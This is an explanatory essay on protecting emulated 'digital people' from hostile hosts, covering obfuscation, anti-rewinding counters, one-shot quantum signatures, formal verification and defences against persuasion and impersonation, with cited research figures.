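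In an abstract revised in June 2026, *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) estimates that its matrix step is at least 2^118 times faster than the method it replaces, and takes less than 10^-31 per cent of the total time needed to evaluate an obfuscated pseudorandom function. Even if the matrix step took a single operation, the whole evaluation would take more than 10^33 operations, or about 16,000 years on 30 million H100s. A computer normally evaluates such a function in well under a million operations. The slowdown in the paper's chosen setting would thus exceed 10^27, so Christiano's 10^10 seems to rely on better methods being found.

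These estimates and the security claim come from a preprint. Diamond iO depends on two non-standard assumptions, one of which, "all-product LWE", is new. The other, "evasive LWE", has been challenged in recent years, and Zero Knowledge's notes for its interview with the team link to several papers with attacks or counterexamples. Suegami says that changes to the construction can prevent the known attacks. The team also decided to ignore the input-length barrier until it has a product to release, reasoning that a scheme that fails to meet the conditions of a proof is not necessarily easy to break. That is sensible for a prototype, but anyone trusting their mind to the scheme would want it to meet those conditions.

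The project set a much larger target for 2026. In its *Machina iO* roadmap, PSE planned to obfuscate and evaluate a program with at least 64 input bits by the third quarter, which would be the first result too large to write out as a table. In a more detailed version of the roadmap, with 20% of the work complete, PSE changed the target to either a demonstration or a concrete estimate of the resources one would need. By then the team had built the circuit for multiplying encrypted numbers, but not the method of refreshing noise that longer inputs require, which it had originally planned to have by November 2025. The newest post about obfuscation on PSE's blog, from May 2026, is about decryption keys for FHE, so there is no public sign that the team met the target by the end of September.

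In *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues (2026) worked out the circuits for a signature scheme whose security requires obfuscated programs. They judged iO that resists quantum computers "largely impractical" and found even the most efficient known version too large for their purpose, so for now they have published the circuits unobfuscated.

### Help from a small chip

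Obfuscation becomes practical if the host's machine contains one small chip whose secrets the host cannot extract. OBSCURE, a system built by Mercadier and colleagues, works this way. It turns a program written in a subset of C into a scrambled version that anyone can run with the help of the chip. Every intermediate value is encrypted whenever it is outside the chip. To run a few instructions, the computer sends the chip encrypted values, and the chip decrypts them, does the calculation and returns an encrypted result. Each value also carries a label that ties it to a particular input, which stops an attacker from mixing values from runs on different inputs.

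They prove that the scheme gives full black-box security if nobody can open the chip. The 2001 impossibility result doesn't apply, because the obfuscated program is useless without the chip. They have published their implementation and tested it on real programs, including the decryption routine of a standard cipher and a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. The tests used a software stand-in for the chip, so they measured how well the scheme runs but not whether a physical chip would resist a determined host.

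In the preprint *HardCODE*, Saha, Sinha and colleagues (2025) claim the first practical demonstration of iO, using a key in tamper-proof hardware. They obfuscated C-17, a standard test circuit with six logic gates and five input bits, and report very small overheads. Their security proof depends partly on heuristic assumptions about a type of cipher. C-17 also has only 32 possible inputs, so the test is little evidence of how well the method would work on a controller.

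A chip like this could run the controller in the hybrid design, but not a brain, because every few instructions require an exchange with the chip. A digital person would again have to trust hardware, though the chip in OBSCURE is much simpler than the processors that researchers broke in 2025 and 2026. Apart from its encryption circuits, it needs less than 1.3 kilobytes of working memory, whereas some earlier secure processors built for obfuscation needed more than 512 kilobytes. A simpler chip has fewer parts to attack, and an engineer could check it more thoroughly.

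The chip stays simple partly because it stores nothing between requests except its keys. It therefore cannot detect when a host reruns a moment of someone's life.

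## Preventing rewinding and unauthorised copies

Sealing hides a digital person's state, but the host can still copy the sealed file. Behera, Cakan and Goyal (2026), in *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography*, note that anyone can copy a classical (non-quantum) program or key bit for bit. The copy carries the same valid signature as the original, and the controller has no memory that would let it distinguish last year's snapshot from today's. In *Secure homes for digital people*, Christiano concludes that on classical computers alone nothing can stop a host from running many valid histories of the same person.

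### The replay attack

Suppose a host wants a password from a digital person who would give it up in only one conversation in a million. The host saves a snapshot, tries a conversation and restores the snapshot if it fails. It has to change something each time, because a deterministic emulation gives the same reply to the same message. After three million attempts, the chance of at least one success is

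1 − (1 − 10^-6)^3,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^-3 ≈ 95%

At one minute per attempt, in real time on one machine, this takes 5.7 years. Running the person at five times human speed would shorten it to about 14 months, and running 1,000 copies side by side at human speed would shorten it to 50 hours. The chips for each copy would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, so the attack would cost $1 billion to $4 billion even without encryption, however many copies ran at once. Running 1,000 copies would also require at least 10 million H100s. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, the attack would cost $1 million to $4 million, which is less than some passwords are worth.

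A host can do much better by saving its progress. Christiano points out that an attacker only has to find one situation in which the person lowers their guard, and can escalate from there. Suppose the conversation has ten stages, and the host succeeds at each one time in four. The whole conversation succeeds about once in a million attempts (4^10 = 1,048,576). But if the host takes a new snapshot after every successful stage, it needs about four tries per stage, or 40 in all. If each stage lasts six seconds, the attack takes four minutes and costs a few thousand dollars. The host must be able to tell from the person's replies whether a stage has succeeded, which may be easy if it is using flattery but hard if it is after a secret the person never hints at.

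The person cannot defend themselves by deciding to stop talking after three suspicious messages, because their count is part of the state and each restart sets it back to zero. They may also have told the host things they no longer remember sharing.

A single timeline would prevent a host from rehearsing on snapshots of a person, but the host might still rehearse on an imitation. It could train a language model on years of the person's letters, try a million approaches on the model and use the best one on the person. The imitation would be less accurate than a snapshot, and the person would remember a failed attempt.

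### A counter that only goes forward

Christiano's simplest defence adds a small, trusted, single-purpose chip that holds a secret signing key and a counter k. The person's state includes the matching public key.

1. The host sends the chip the next input, x.
2. The chip signs x together with the current value of k, then adds one to k.
3. The host gives the controller the person's state, the input and the signature.
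4. The controller advances the person only if the signature is valid and k matches the step number recorded in the state.

Suppose the person is at step 500 and the host submits "hello". The chip signs ("hello", 500) and moves its counter to 501. If the host then reloads the snapshot from step 500 and tries "goodbye", the chip will sign only ("goodbye", 501), and the controller rejects it because the snapshot needs an input numbered 500.

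The chip must authorise periods without input as well as messages. Otherwise the host could leave the person alone for an hour, see what they did, then reload the snapshot and deliver a message at the beginning of that hour. Signing every 0.1-millisecond step would take 10,000 signatures a second. A home could instead accept input once a second, with one signature covering whatever arrived in that second or confirming that nothing did. The chip can sign a hash of the input, so it never has to handle the input itself.

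The counter blocks different histories but not exact repeats. A host that stores both the snapshot and the signed inputs can present them again and make the person live through the same hour, and the controller cannot detect it. The host learns nothing new from a repeat, so an interrogator would have no motive to run one, but a cruel host could repeat a painful hour indefinitely.

A trusted outsider could keep the counter instead of a chip, if the person can tolerate waiting for a reply from the outsider for each new input. With one input a second, a 70-millisecond round trip across the Atlantic would hardly matter. The person could also divide the job among seven friends and require signatures from any five. Any two groups of five share at least three members, so even if two friends are dishonest, at least one honest friend belongs to both groups and will refuse to sign a second input with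 the same number. The person can also keep running while two friends are offline.

### Rollback protection in existing devices

Phone makers already face rewinding, because a thief who can rewind a phone can guess its passcode. In 2016 Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge removed the memory chip from an iPhone 5c and copied it. He could then try several passcodes and restore the copy, which reset the phone's count of wrong guesses. He estimated that trying every four-digit code would take less than two days.

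Engineers now use several methods to stop a device from accepting old data, a protection they call rollback protection.

| Method | How it works | Limit for a digital person |
|---|---|---|
| Fuses in a processor | A major software update permanently burns a fuse, and the chip refuses versions older than the fuses allow | A chip has few spare fuses, so they can record software updates but not moments of a life |
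| Replay-protected storage in phones | The storage chip numbers each write with a 32-bit counter and checks it with a key it shares with the processor | The counter would last 136 years at one write a second, but anyone who extracts the shared key can forge messages |
| Counters for Intel SGX | Protected software asks the machine to increase a stored number | Tests found the counters slow, and they wore out quickly |
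| Protected virtual machines | The processor stops the host's software from putting old data into a running machine's memory | This does not cover a saved disk image, which the host can replace with an older one |

The SGX figures come from researchers at ETH Zurich, who reported in 2017 that increasing a counter once took 80 to 250 milliseconds and that the memory wore out after roughly a million increases. At one input a second, a digital person would wear out such a counter in about 12 days. The researchers had a group of machines keep counters for one another, so an attacker would have to reset all of them, as in the arrangement with seven friends.

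The counter also has to withstand attacks from the host it is meant to restrain, even while it sits in the host's building. Researchers have extracted signing keys from protected processors and made the processors run on out-of-date memory. A host with the counter chip's key could sign any number of different inputs for step 500. A counter chip could be much simpler than those processors and sit inside a tamper-responding module, which would make it harder to attack. Keeping the counter in another building, under someone else's control, seems safer still.

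### Using a public ledger

A reader replying to Christiano suggested using a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain and extend in hash-linked blocks. Adding a block to a "proof of work" blockchain such as Bitcoin takes a lot of computation.

The digital person would regularly add a post to the ledger containing their name, a hash of their state and a pointer to their previous post. They would then refuse to continue until the network had added many more blocks after it. If they found posts from a later version of themselves, or from too many versions, they would know that somebody had rewound or forked them, and they could stop running. The ledger would also tell them the approximate date and, from the time between posts, how fast they were running. Copies could leave one another encrypted messages about how their hosts treated them, and could tolerate copying by hosts with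 good reputations.

The ledger makes rewinding take more computation but doesn't prevent it, because the host controls what the person sees. The host can show them an old copy of the ledger that ends before the posts that would reveal the rewinding, then add blocks of its own. Bitcoin's network adds a block about every ten minutes, so 100 blocks take roughly 17 hours. A host with 1% of the network's computing power would need 69 days to fake that many, but it can pause the person while it does so and write false times on the blocks, so the person won't notice the delay.

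The host can still rewind the person between posts to the ledger. If the person posts once a day, the host can try a million conversations and keep only the last one for the evening's post. To prevent this, the person would have to post after every message and wait before replying. They could pause while waiting, but their friends would still get answers 17 hours late. A ledger therefore suits rare decisions, such as consenting to a fork, better than conversation. It also cannot detect exact copies, because identical copies make identical posts.

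The reader suspected that a "proof of stake" ledger would work better. Its maintainers deposit money and sign each block, so a controller could check their signatures. In effect, thousands of strangers would keep the person's counter instead of seven friends. They would be difficult to bribe or coerce all at once, but an old snapshot records only the maintainers from when it was taken, and some of them may since have sold their keys.

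### Devices that reveal one of two secrets

Christiano also considers a device that is less capable than a chip with a counter. It holds two secrets and will reveal either one, but never both. A trusted manufacturer gives each device a serial number n and stores two signatures in it, one on (n, 0) and one on (n, 1). He thinks such devices would be somewhat easier to build than general trusted hardware.

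1. The person's state lists 100 devices that will authorise the next step.
2. The host submits an input and the serial numbers of 100 unused devices for the step after that.
3. The controller hashes the input and the new serial numbers into a string of 100 bits, outputs the string and waits.
4. The host reads one secret from each listed device, choosing the secret for 0 or 1 according to the corresponding bit.
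5. The controller checks all 100 signatures and advances the person.

With only four devices, "hello" might hash to 0110 and "goodbye" to 0011. Once the host has authorised "hello", it can't authorise "goodbye" from the same snapshot, because it would need the other secret from the second and fourth devices. The new serial numbers also go into the hash, so the host can't attach two different sets of devices to the same input either.

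The number of devices is a serious obstacle. At 100 devices per step and one step a second, a person would use 3.15 billion a year. Even at one cent each, these would cost about $32 million, though this is small next to the current price of the chips that run the person. If the person accepted only 200 messages a day at fixed times, with 100 devices per message, they would need 7.3 million a year.

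A 100-bit string is also too short. The host chooses the input and the new devices, and it can compute the hash on its own computers without using any device, so it only has to find two different submissions with the same string. By the birthday paradox, this takes about 2^50 trials instead of 2^100. A graphics chip computing ten billion hashes a second would need about 31 hours. The host could then use one set of revealed secrets to authorise two histories.

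A string of 256 bits would raise the work to about 2^128 trials, but the person would then need more than eight billion devices a year. Alternatively, the hash could include a secret key, so that only the controller can compute it. The host would then have to run the controller for every trial. If each run took a second and a half, 2^50 runs one after another would take more than 50 million years.

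The protection is also weaker if a host can extract both secrets from some of the devices. If it does this for half of the 100 devices, its two strings need to agree only on the other 50 bits, and finding such a pair takes about 2^25 trials, or 34 million. Devices can also fail. If each one works 99.9% of the time, all 100 work only 90% of the time, and a person who takes one step a second would be stuck within about ten seconds. To prevent this, the controller would have to accept a few missing secrets, but then a host could also use two strings that differ in a few places. The manufacturer must be honest as well, because anyone with its signing key can produce both secrets for every device.

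### Secrets that nobody can copy

Quantum computers might remove the need for a trusted manufacturer. A quantum memory can hold a superposition, a combination of several values at once. Measuring it gives one of those values and destroys the rest, and no machine can copy an unknown superposition. A host could therefore hold a secret on its own quantum computer without being able to copy it.

The controller needs a way to check that the host holds such a secret. Christiano adapts an idea from the computer scientist Urmila Mahadev, with whom he once worked on this problem. The idea uses a function f for which each output comes from exactly two inputs. Only someone with a secret key can find both inputs from an output.

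Suppose f gives the same output for the inputs 010 and 111. The host's quantum computer runs f on a superposition of all eight possible inputs and measures only the output, which leaves a superposition of 010 and 111. If the host measures this directly, it gets one of the two inputs at random and loses the other. If it first applies a standard operation called a Hadamard transform, it instead gets a random string with an even number of 1s in the positions where the two inputs differ. Here those are the first and third positions, so the possible results are 000, 010, 101 and 111. The controller has both inputs, so it can check the result. A host that held only one of the inputs would have to guess and would fail half the time, so its chance of passing 100 such tests would be one in 2^100.

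A host can thus reveal an input or pass the test, but under a standard assumption about lattices it cannot reliably do both with the same secret. This resembles the one-of-two device but doesn't require trusting a manufacturer.

Christiano's full sketch would reuse the secrets. Before each step, the controller would have the quantum computer turn the old secrets into new ones through a series of encrypted operations. It would then request measurements to prove that the change had happened and could not be reversed. Christiano says this part would need an expert, and he gives the overall idea at least 85% odds of working. It is a research proposal, and no one has published a proof of it.

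### Keys that can sign only once

Later work on one-shot signatures offers a more definite way to get the same protection. Anyone with a quantum computer can create a one-shot key pair from public parameters. The public key is ordinary data, but the secret key is a quantum state that can sign only one message, chosen by the owner. Even the person who created the secret key cannot copy it.

In the leading constructions, each public key corresponds to a hidden set of strings. Suppose the set is {010, 011, 100, 101}. A signature on a bit is any member that starts with that bit, and the secret key is a superposition of all four members. To sign 0, the owner measures the first bit. If the result is 0, the owner measures the rest and gets, say, 011. If the result is 1, the owner first applies a quantum operation that moves the state into the half of the set that starts with 0, then measures. Either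 way, the owner ends up with one ordinary string, and the superposition is gone. A second signature would require another member of the set, and finding two members amounts to finding two inputs with the same hash.

A controller could use these keys as follows.

1. The person's state contains the public key for the next step.
2. The host creates a new key pair. With the old secret key, it signs a hash of the next input and the new public key.
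3. The controller checks the signature, advances the person and stores the new public key in their state.

To give an old snapshot a different input, the host would have to sign a second message with a key that no longer exists.

*Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* (Liu, Raizes and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest formal version of this idea. It constructs programs that keep an internal state and that a user can run locally but cannot fork or roll back. Its main example is a company that rents out software but doesn't want to run it for each customer. The size of the quantum token depends on the length of the program's code and hardly at all on how many steps it will run, which would suit a digital person with a long life. The paper also describes how to transfer a program to another machine over an ordinary network. The receiver creates a new key, the sender uses up its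 old key to approve it, and the program continues from the same state on the receiver's machine. A digital person could change hosts this way without leaving a usable copy behind.

Their proof is for an idealised setting in which everyone can query a perfectly sealed box. In practice, obfuscation would have to replace the box. They leave a suitable definition of security and a construction without the box to future work, and warn that some definitions may be impossible to meet.

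Researchers have needed several attempts to get even the signatures right. Ryan Amos and colleagues introduced them in 2020, but their security proof had a critical flaw, as Muraleedharan and colleagues recount. Omri Shmueli and Mark Zhandry published the first construction with a sound proof in 2025. *A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme* (Huang and Vaikuntanathan, 2025) then simplified that construction and corrected an error in a paper that had built on it. Outside the idealised setting, the simplified version assumes that learning with errors is hard and that obfuscation can be made to resist quantum computers, which is still an open problem.

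The keys have become much smaller. At security level λ, an attacker needs about 2^λ operations. Huang and Vaikuntanathan reduced the secret key from on the order of λ^4 quantum bits (qubits) to λ^2, and *Unclonable Cryptography in Linear Quantum Memory* (Shmueli and Zhandry, 2025) reduced it to on the order of λ in the idealised setting. At a security level of 128, ignoring constant factors, the key would shrink from 268 million qubits to 16,000 and then to 128. Smaller keys matter because quantum states decay, and Shmueli and Zhandry expect long-term storage to be among the hardest things to provide. A digital person's host would have to keep the current key intact between messages and throughout any pause.

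Creating and using a key needs more qubits than storing one. Muraleedharan and colleagues, who work at two quantum technology companies, counted the error-corrected qubits and basic operations for their own simplified version.

| Security level (λ) | Error-corrected qubits | Operations to create a key | Operations to sign one bit, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 206 | 226,000 | 311,000 |
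| 6 | 745 | 19 million | 24 million |
| 10 | 2,438 | 678 million | 761 million |

The highest level in the table, 10, offers almost no security, since 2^10 is only 1,024. The paper's formulas give at least 550,000 error-corrected qubits at level 128. If each operation took a microsecond and the machine did one at a time, creating and using one key at level 10 would take 24 minutes, though a real machine could do many at once. None of these figures includes obfuscation. The simplified version is also insecure as it stands, because an attacker who feeds linked inputs into two runs of the key generator gets two copies of the same secret key. Preventing this would require obfuscating a quantum circuit, and no practical method for that exists.

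A home might work with something weaker than a full one-shot signature. *Revocable Quantum Digital Signatures* (2023) constructs a variant in which anyone can check a signature on 0, but only someone with a secret key can check a signature on 1. *Quantum Cryptography and Hardness of Non-Collapsing Measurements* (2025) describes another variant, the one-shot MAC, which also needs a secret key for checking. Both assume only that the learning with errors problem is hard, and the controller could hold the secret key. But a host can run the controller as often as it likes and see which signatures it accepts, so someone would first have to prove that the variants stay secure under such probing.

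Quantum copy protection would stop someone from forking an emulated mind, but not from interrogating it endlessly. Under Behera and colleagues' definition, nobody can split a copy-protected program into two working ones, but its owner can still run it on any inputs any number of times. *How to Copy-Protect Malleable-Puncturable Cryptographic Functionalities Under Arbitrary Challenge Distributions* (Çakan and Goyal, 2025) extends the method to a broad class of cryptographic functions, again assuming obfuscation, but that class does not include brains.

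### Undoing a quantum signature

*Conversable Quantum Fire in the Standard Model* (2026) explains how the owner of a one-shot key can test it without using it up. The owner signs a random message on the quantum computer, checks the signature there without measuring it, and then reverses every operation. An honest host would want to do this regularly to check that the key had not decayed.

A dishonest host could use the same trick to rewind the person. The host would sign an input without measuring the signature, pass it, still unmeasured, to a controller running on the quantum computer, and read only the person's reply. Every valid signature leads to the same reply, so reading the reply does not damage the key. The host could then reverse the computation and try another input. Christiano accepts that his protocol fails if an attacker can run the whole home in superposition. He expects machines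 with quadrillions of qubits to exist eventually.

In the hybrid design, the host might not need a machine that large. It can compute the person's encrypted reply to any message on ordinary chips, because computing on homomorphically encrypted data requires no permission. Only the controller, which decrypts the reply, would have to run in superposition. Each check would take an estimated 10^17 operations, which is still about 150 million times as many as creating a key at level 10. But any improvement that reduced the computation the digital person needs for obfuscation would also make this attack easier.

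Liu and colleagues' definition of security allows for such behaviour. It limits how many inputs an attacker effectively learns about, not how many times the program runs. They note that an earlier scheme for stateless programs was meaningful only for functions with unpredictable outputs. A digital person's state determines their reply to a particular message. Adding random data to the reply would probably not help, since the host could read the words and leave the random part unread.

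A small chip that accepts only ordinary data would stop this attack, because the host would have to measure the signature before submitting it. *Cryptography without Long-Term Quantum Memory and Global Entanglement* (2025) uses an assumption of this kind to build obfuscated programs that keep a state without long-term quantum memory. *Beyond NISQ Assumptions* (2026) similarly restricts attackers to classical queries to build one-of-two devices from quantum states. The chip in OBSCURE, which stores only its keys, might be enough to run the controller in such a design. The digital person would have to trust hardware again, but the quantum key would keep the record of past steps, so the chip would not need a counter that a host could reset.

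Quantum protection does not cover snapshots taken before it was set up. Somebody who kept one could make many copies and repeat the set-up separately for each. Once the protection is in place, the home should replace its quantum secret regularly. If the old secrets no longer exist, a host that acquires an enormous quantum computer in 50 years could copy the current person but could not revive their earlier snapshots.

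### Forking by consent

A person with a single timeline may still want to fork, perhaps to take two jobs or to leave a copy with a distant friend. The controller must then authorise exactly one extra copy.

To authorise a copy of themselves using a counter chip, the person first obtains the public key of a second chip and checks the manufacturer's signature on it. They then approve the new copy's starting state, which accepts inputs only from the second chip. The host cannot use the same approval to start another copy, because the second chip will sign only one input for each step. With one-of-two devices, the person would name a separate set of devices for each copy. In Christiano's quantum sketch, the quantum computer would expand 100 secrets into 400. The controller would use up 200 of them to check the work and give 100 to each copy, so copying would require no new trusted hardware.

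A person's approval of a fork must be part of the protected timeline. Otherwise, a host could replay the moment of decision until the person agreed. A person might also agree to a fork and find that the second copy was never started, since nobody has to run it.

### Backups and the single timeline

All these defences make old snapshots useless to rescuers as well as attackers. Suppose a fire destroys the computer that runs a digital person, and a friend has last night's backup. The counter has advanced by thousands of steps since then, and the controller has no way to distinguish a rescue from a malicious rewind, so it would refuse to run the backup.

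The friend can recover the person completely if someone has kept every signed input since the backup. The controller will accept those inputs in the original order, and because the emulation is deterministic, the person will reach exactly the state they were in before the fire. If the outside world sends the person one megabit a second for 16 hours a day, a day's inputs take up 7.2 gigabytes, compared with about 4 petabytes for the state. At five times human speed, replaying a day would take just under five hours, and the person would live through that day again, including anything painful. A hostile host would keep no such record for the friend, so the home should have each input stored elsewhere as it arrives.

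Recovering the state is not enough if the equipment that authorises new inputs is also gone.

| Defence | What happens if its equipment fails | What the person needs in order to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Counter chip on the host's site | No chip can sign the next input | Permission to use a new chip |
| Counter that seven friends keep | Nothing, as long as five can still sign | Permission to appoint new friends if three are lost |
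| One-of-two devices | The person is stuck if too many of the listed devices fail | Permission to name new devices |
| One-shot quantum key | The person is stuck, because nobody could have made a spare | Permission to use a new key |
| Public ledger | The ledger survives, but its later posts make a restored person refuse to continue | A trusted statement on the ledger that the original is lost |

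Whoever can give this permission can also rewind the person. If one friend can declare the original lost, a host only has to deceive or bribe that friend, but if all seven must agree, a single death could make recovery impossible. A waiting period would help against false reports by giving the original time to object that they were still running. But a host that had cut the person off would block the objection. The friends would then revive a backup in good faith, creating a second person while the host still held the first captive.

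In that case, it matters a lot where the counter is kept. If it is in the host's building, it will keep authorising the captive to run after the friends have revived the backup. If the friends keep the counter themselves, they can stop signing for the old copy the moment they start the new one. The host could then give the captive no new input, and could only replay what had already happened. But this would end the captive's life, and whatever they had experienced since the last recorded input would be lost. A person setting up a home should tell their friends in advance whether to do this, and the oldest backup they would be willing to be revived from.

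## Dealing with the outside world from inside the home

Sealing keeps a host from reading or editing a digital person, and a single timeline keeps it from trying the same conversation again and again. But a person who wants friends, work or news still has to receive messages, and a hostile host can use them to attack without breaking the cryptography. It can send a file that makes the home's software malfunction, or use flattery, fear or deception to persuade the occupant to give up their own code.

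### Searching the home for faults

If the home's code is public, a host can look for faults without touching the sealed version. It can run its own copy of the home with a dummy state inside and send it malformed messages until one has an unintended effect. At a million operations per attempt, a single H100 could try a trillion messages in about four hours. The host would then send the real occupant only the message that works, so restricting the occupant to a single timeline would not prevent the attack.

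The home's designers can run the same search first, but they can't try every message, because there are about 10^241 possible 100-byte messages alone. Formal verification avoids this limit by proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification on every possible input. A program called a proof assistant checks each step of the proof.

seL4 is a microkernel, a deliberately small operating system core that controls which memory and devices other programs may use. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes it as the most significant achievement so far in practical formal verification. It has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, according to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026). *It's Time* (2016) reports that the proofs show that the compiled program matches its specification and keeps other programs from reading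 or altering one another's data. *OpenBSD formal driver verification with SeL4* (2023) notes that seL4's maintainers have kept the proofs up to date as the code changes.

The seL4 kernel handles each request in two phases. It first checks the input and the sender's permissions without changing anything, and acts only if every check succeeds. The same design would suit a home well, because the home could reject a malformed letter before it affected the occupant.

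However, proofs take a lot of work. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) reports that proving one further property of seL4, that information cannot leak between separated programs, took about 51 person-months and 27,756 lines of proof for 8,830 lines of C. At that rate, a home with ten million lines of code would take about 4,800 person-years. Software that writes proofs could greatly reduce this work, since a proof assistant checks a machine's proof as strictly as a human's.

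### What a proof leaves out

seL4's proofs depend on assumptions, which *HYDRA* (2017) lists. They assume that the assembly code and the start-up code are correct, that the kernel manages the processor's caches properly, and that no untrusted device can write directly to memory. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware and that nothing leaks through timing.

On an ordinary computer in a hostile host's building, the assumption about tampering is unsafe. Sealing replaces it with an assumption about cryptography, because the controller would reject any state that the host had altered. The host can still see when each reply leaves, so if a person takes longer to answer questions about a certain friend, the host can learn something from the delay. To prevent this, the home could send a fixed-size packet every few seconds, whether or not the person had said anything, but this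 would add a slight lag to every conversation.

A proof also shows only that the home meets its specification. If the specification lets the occupant export their own state, even a fully verified home will export it whenever they ask.

These limits favour a simple home. A program that accepts only plain text of up to 1,000 characters can be short enough to verify, whereas video players and three-dimensional worlds can run to millions of lines of code. The home could still have scenery, music and avatars. Designers could put these in separate compartments that cannot read the state S, and verify a small core that guards S and controls everything that leaves the home. A hostile video might then take over the video player and show the occupant false pictures, but it could not copy their memories. The occupant could also replace a faulty player without changing the core.

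### Persuasion

Even with flawless software, people could still make decisions that put them at risk. In *Secure homes for digital people*, Christiano worries that someone might persuade him to output his own source code, especially if they could rewind him and try again.

The best evidence on how persuasive machines have become is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, and registered their plans in advance. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table compares changes in opinion with those after a chat unrelated to politics.

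| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Further points gained by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who had talked to the AI gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional fundraisers.

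The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at spotting false claims.

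None of this shows that an AI could talk someone into surrendering their mind. The participants were paid volunteers, and changing one's view of a policy or giving away a few pence is very different from handing a stranger unlimited power over one's life. The persuaders were also strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI's advantage may not hold against people the listener already knows and trusts. A digital person's old friends might therefore help them resist. But a hostile host would have years instead of 14 minutes, could tailor its lies to one victim, and would need to succeed only once.

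The experiment with the slowed AI suggests a simple defence. A home could limit strangers to about 50 words every minute and a half, and exempt friends. A persuader could still do harm, because even the slowed AI was about as effective as the coached debaters. The home should measure the limit in the occupant's own time. Otherwise, a host that ran someone at a tenth of human speed could send them ten times as many words in each minute they experienced.

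### Tying one's own hands

A stronger defence is for the home to have no command that reveals S, so that a person could not disclose it even if they wanted to. At 50 bits a second, roughly the rate of speech, dictating 4 petabytes would take about 20 million years. Christiano considers denying himself the ability to inspect his own source, though he suspects that enough persuasion could still get him into trouble.

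This protection would require the occupant to give up control over their own mind. They could not look for signs of tampering, show a doctor a fault in their emulation or take a readable copy to a better kind of home. The home could allow one exception by sending the state in sealed form to another home whose public key the occupant's friends have checked. The occupant could then move, but a doctor still could not diagnose faults in the emulation.

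A waiting period would leave the occupant freer. The home could accept a request to release the code but act on it only after some months, and only if the occupant still agreed. Some evidence suggests this would help. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants in the policy experiments again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a digital person might keep talking to the same persuader during the wait, which those participants presumably did not.

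The home would have to measure the wait both in calendar time and in time the occupant has lived through. If it counted only calendar time, a host could pause the occupant until the wait was over, and the occupant would feel only a moment pass. If it counted only lived time, an occupant running at five times human speed would complete a 30-day wait in six days, which might be too quick for friends to intervene. But a long wait could be fatal if the host was about to close and the occupant urgently needed to leave.

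The occupant could also require consent from three of five trusted friends. If an attacker had an independent 10% chance of deceiving each friend, the chance of deceiving at least three would be under 1%. But one good lie might work on all five. The friends would also gain power over the occupant's life. If the occupant came to hate the home, the friends could refuse to let them leave. The occupant would also have to replace friends who died or drifted away.

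Any such rule must also cover changes to the rule itself, or a persuader would first ask the occupant to abolish it. Pausing should be exempt, since it gives nothing away and the occupant may need it at once. A permanent stop is harder to decide on, because someone could talk the occupant into that too, but a veto by friends would amount to forcing the occupant to live. A short wait without a veto seems a reasonable compromise.

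### Knowing who is calling

An occupant who relies on friends has to know that a message is really from them. Suppose Alice and Bob live in separate homes and exchanged public keys years ago, when they had good reason to trust the exchange. Their homes could set up a private call as follows.

1. Each home picks a temporary secret number and sends the other a value computed from it.
2. Each home signs both values with its permanent secret key and checks the other's signature. A recorded signature from an earlier call will not match, because the values are new.
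3. Each home combines its own temporary secret with the value it received. Both get the same result, which they use as the key for encrypting the call.
4. When the call ends, both homes delete the temporary secrets and the key.

A toy version of the third step uses powers of 5 and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. Alice's secret is 6, so she calculates 5^6 and sends the remainder, 8. Bob's secret is 15, so he calculates 5^15 and sends the remainder, 19. Alice raises Bob's 19 to the power 6, Bob raises Alice's 8 to the power 15, and both get a remainder of 2. The host sees 8 and 19 but neither secret. With numbers hundreds of digits long, no known method lets an ordinary computer work out the shared result from what the host sees in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer could, so the homes would need a newer method to protect calls that a host might record and keep for decades.

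The host can still cut the call off, delay it, and see when it happens and how long it lasts.

A thief who steals Bob's permanent key can call Alice, pose as Bob and ask her to approve something, and she can't tell the two apart by cryptography alone. Someone could also force Bob to make that call, in which case the signature would be Bob's own. The thief can't use the stolen key to decrypt earlier calls, because the temporary secrets no longer exist. The key also doesn't let the thief passively eavesdrop on later calls between Alice and the real Bob.

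Bob's key is safer if he is a digital person, whose sealed home hides it along with his memories, than if he is a biological person who keeps it on a phone. If he learns that it has been stolen, he can announce a new key and ask mutual friends to sign the announcement. Alice's host could block that announcement, so her home should treat any key as doubtful unless its owner has renewed it recently, perhaps within a month. But a host that blocked the renewals could then make Alice distrust everyone she knows.

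Alice might try to recognise Bob by his humour, his spelling or the way he thinks, but people are worse at this than they expect. In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), ten groups of three friends played a game over text. One friend, the judge, chatted with the other two, one of whom was imitating the other, and had to say which was genuine. The judges were right in 17 of 30 rounds, about as often as if they had guessed. The rules barred personal questions unrelated to the set topic, so Alice would do better if she asked about something that only she and Bob knew.

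### Imitations built from what a person says

An attacker with a language model trained on the sealed person's letters may not need the person. Besides rehearsing on the model, the attacker could use it to fool the person's friends or predict the person's decisions. Encryption hides the letters from the host, but a careless or bribed correspondent might supply them.

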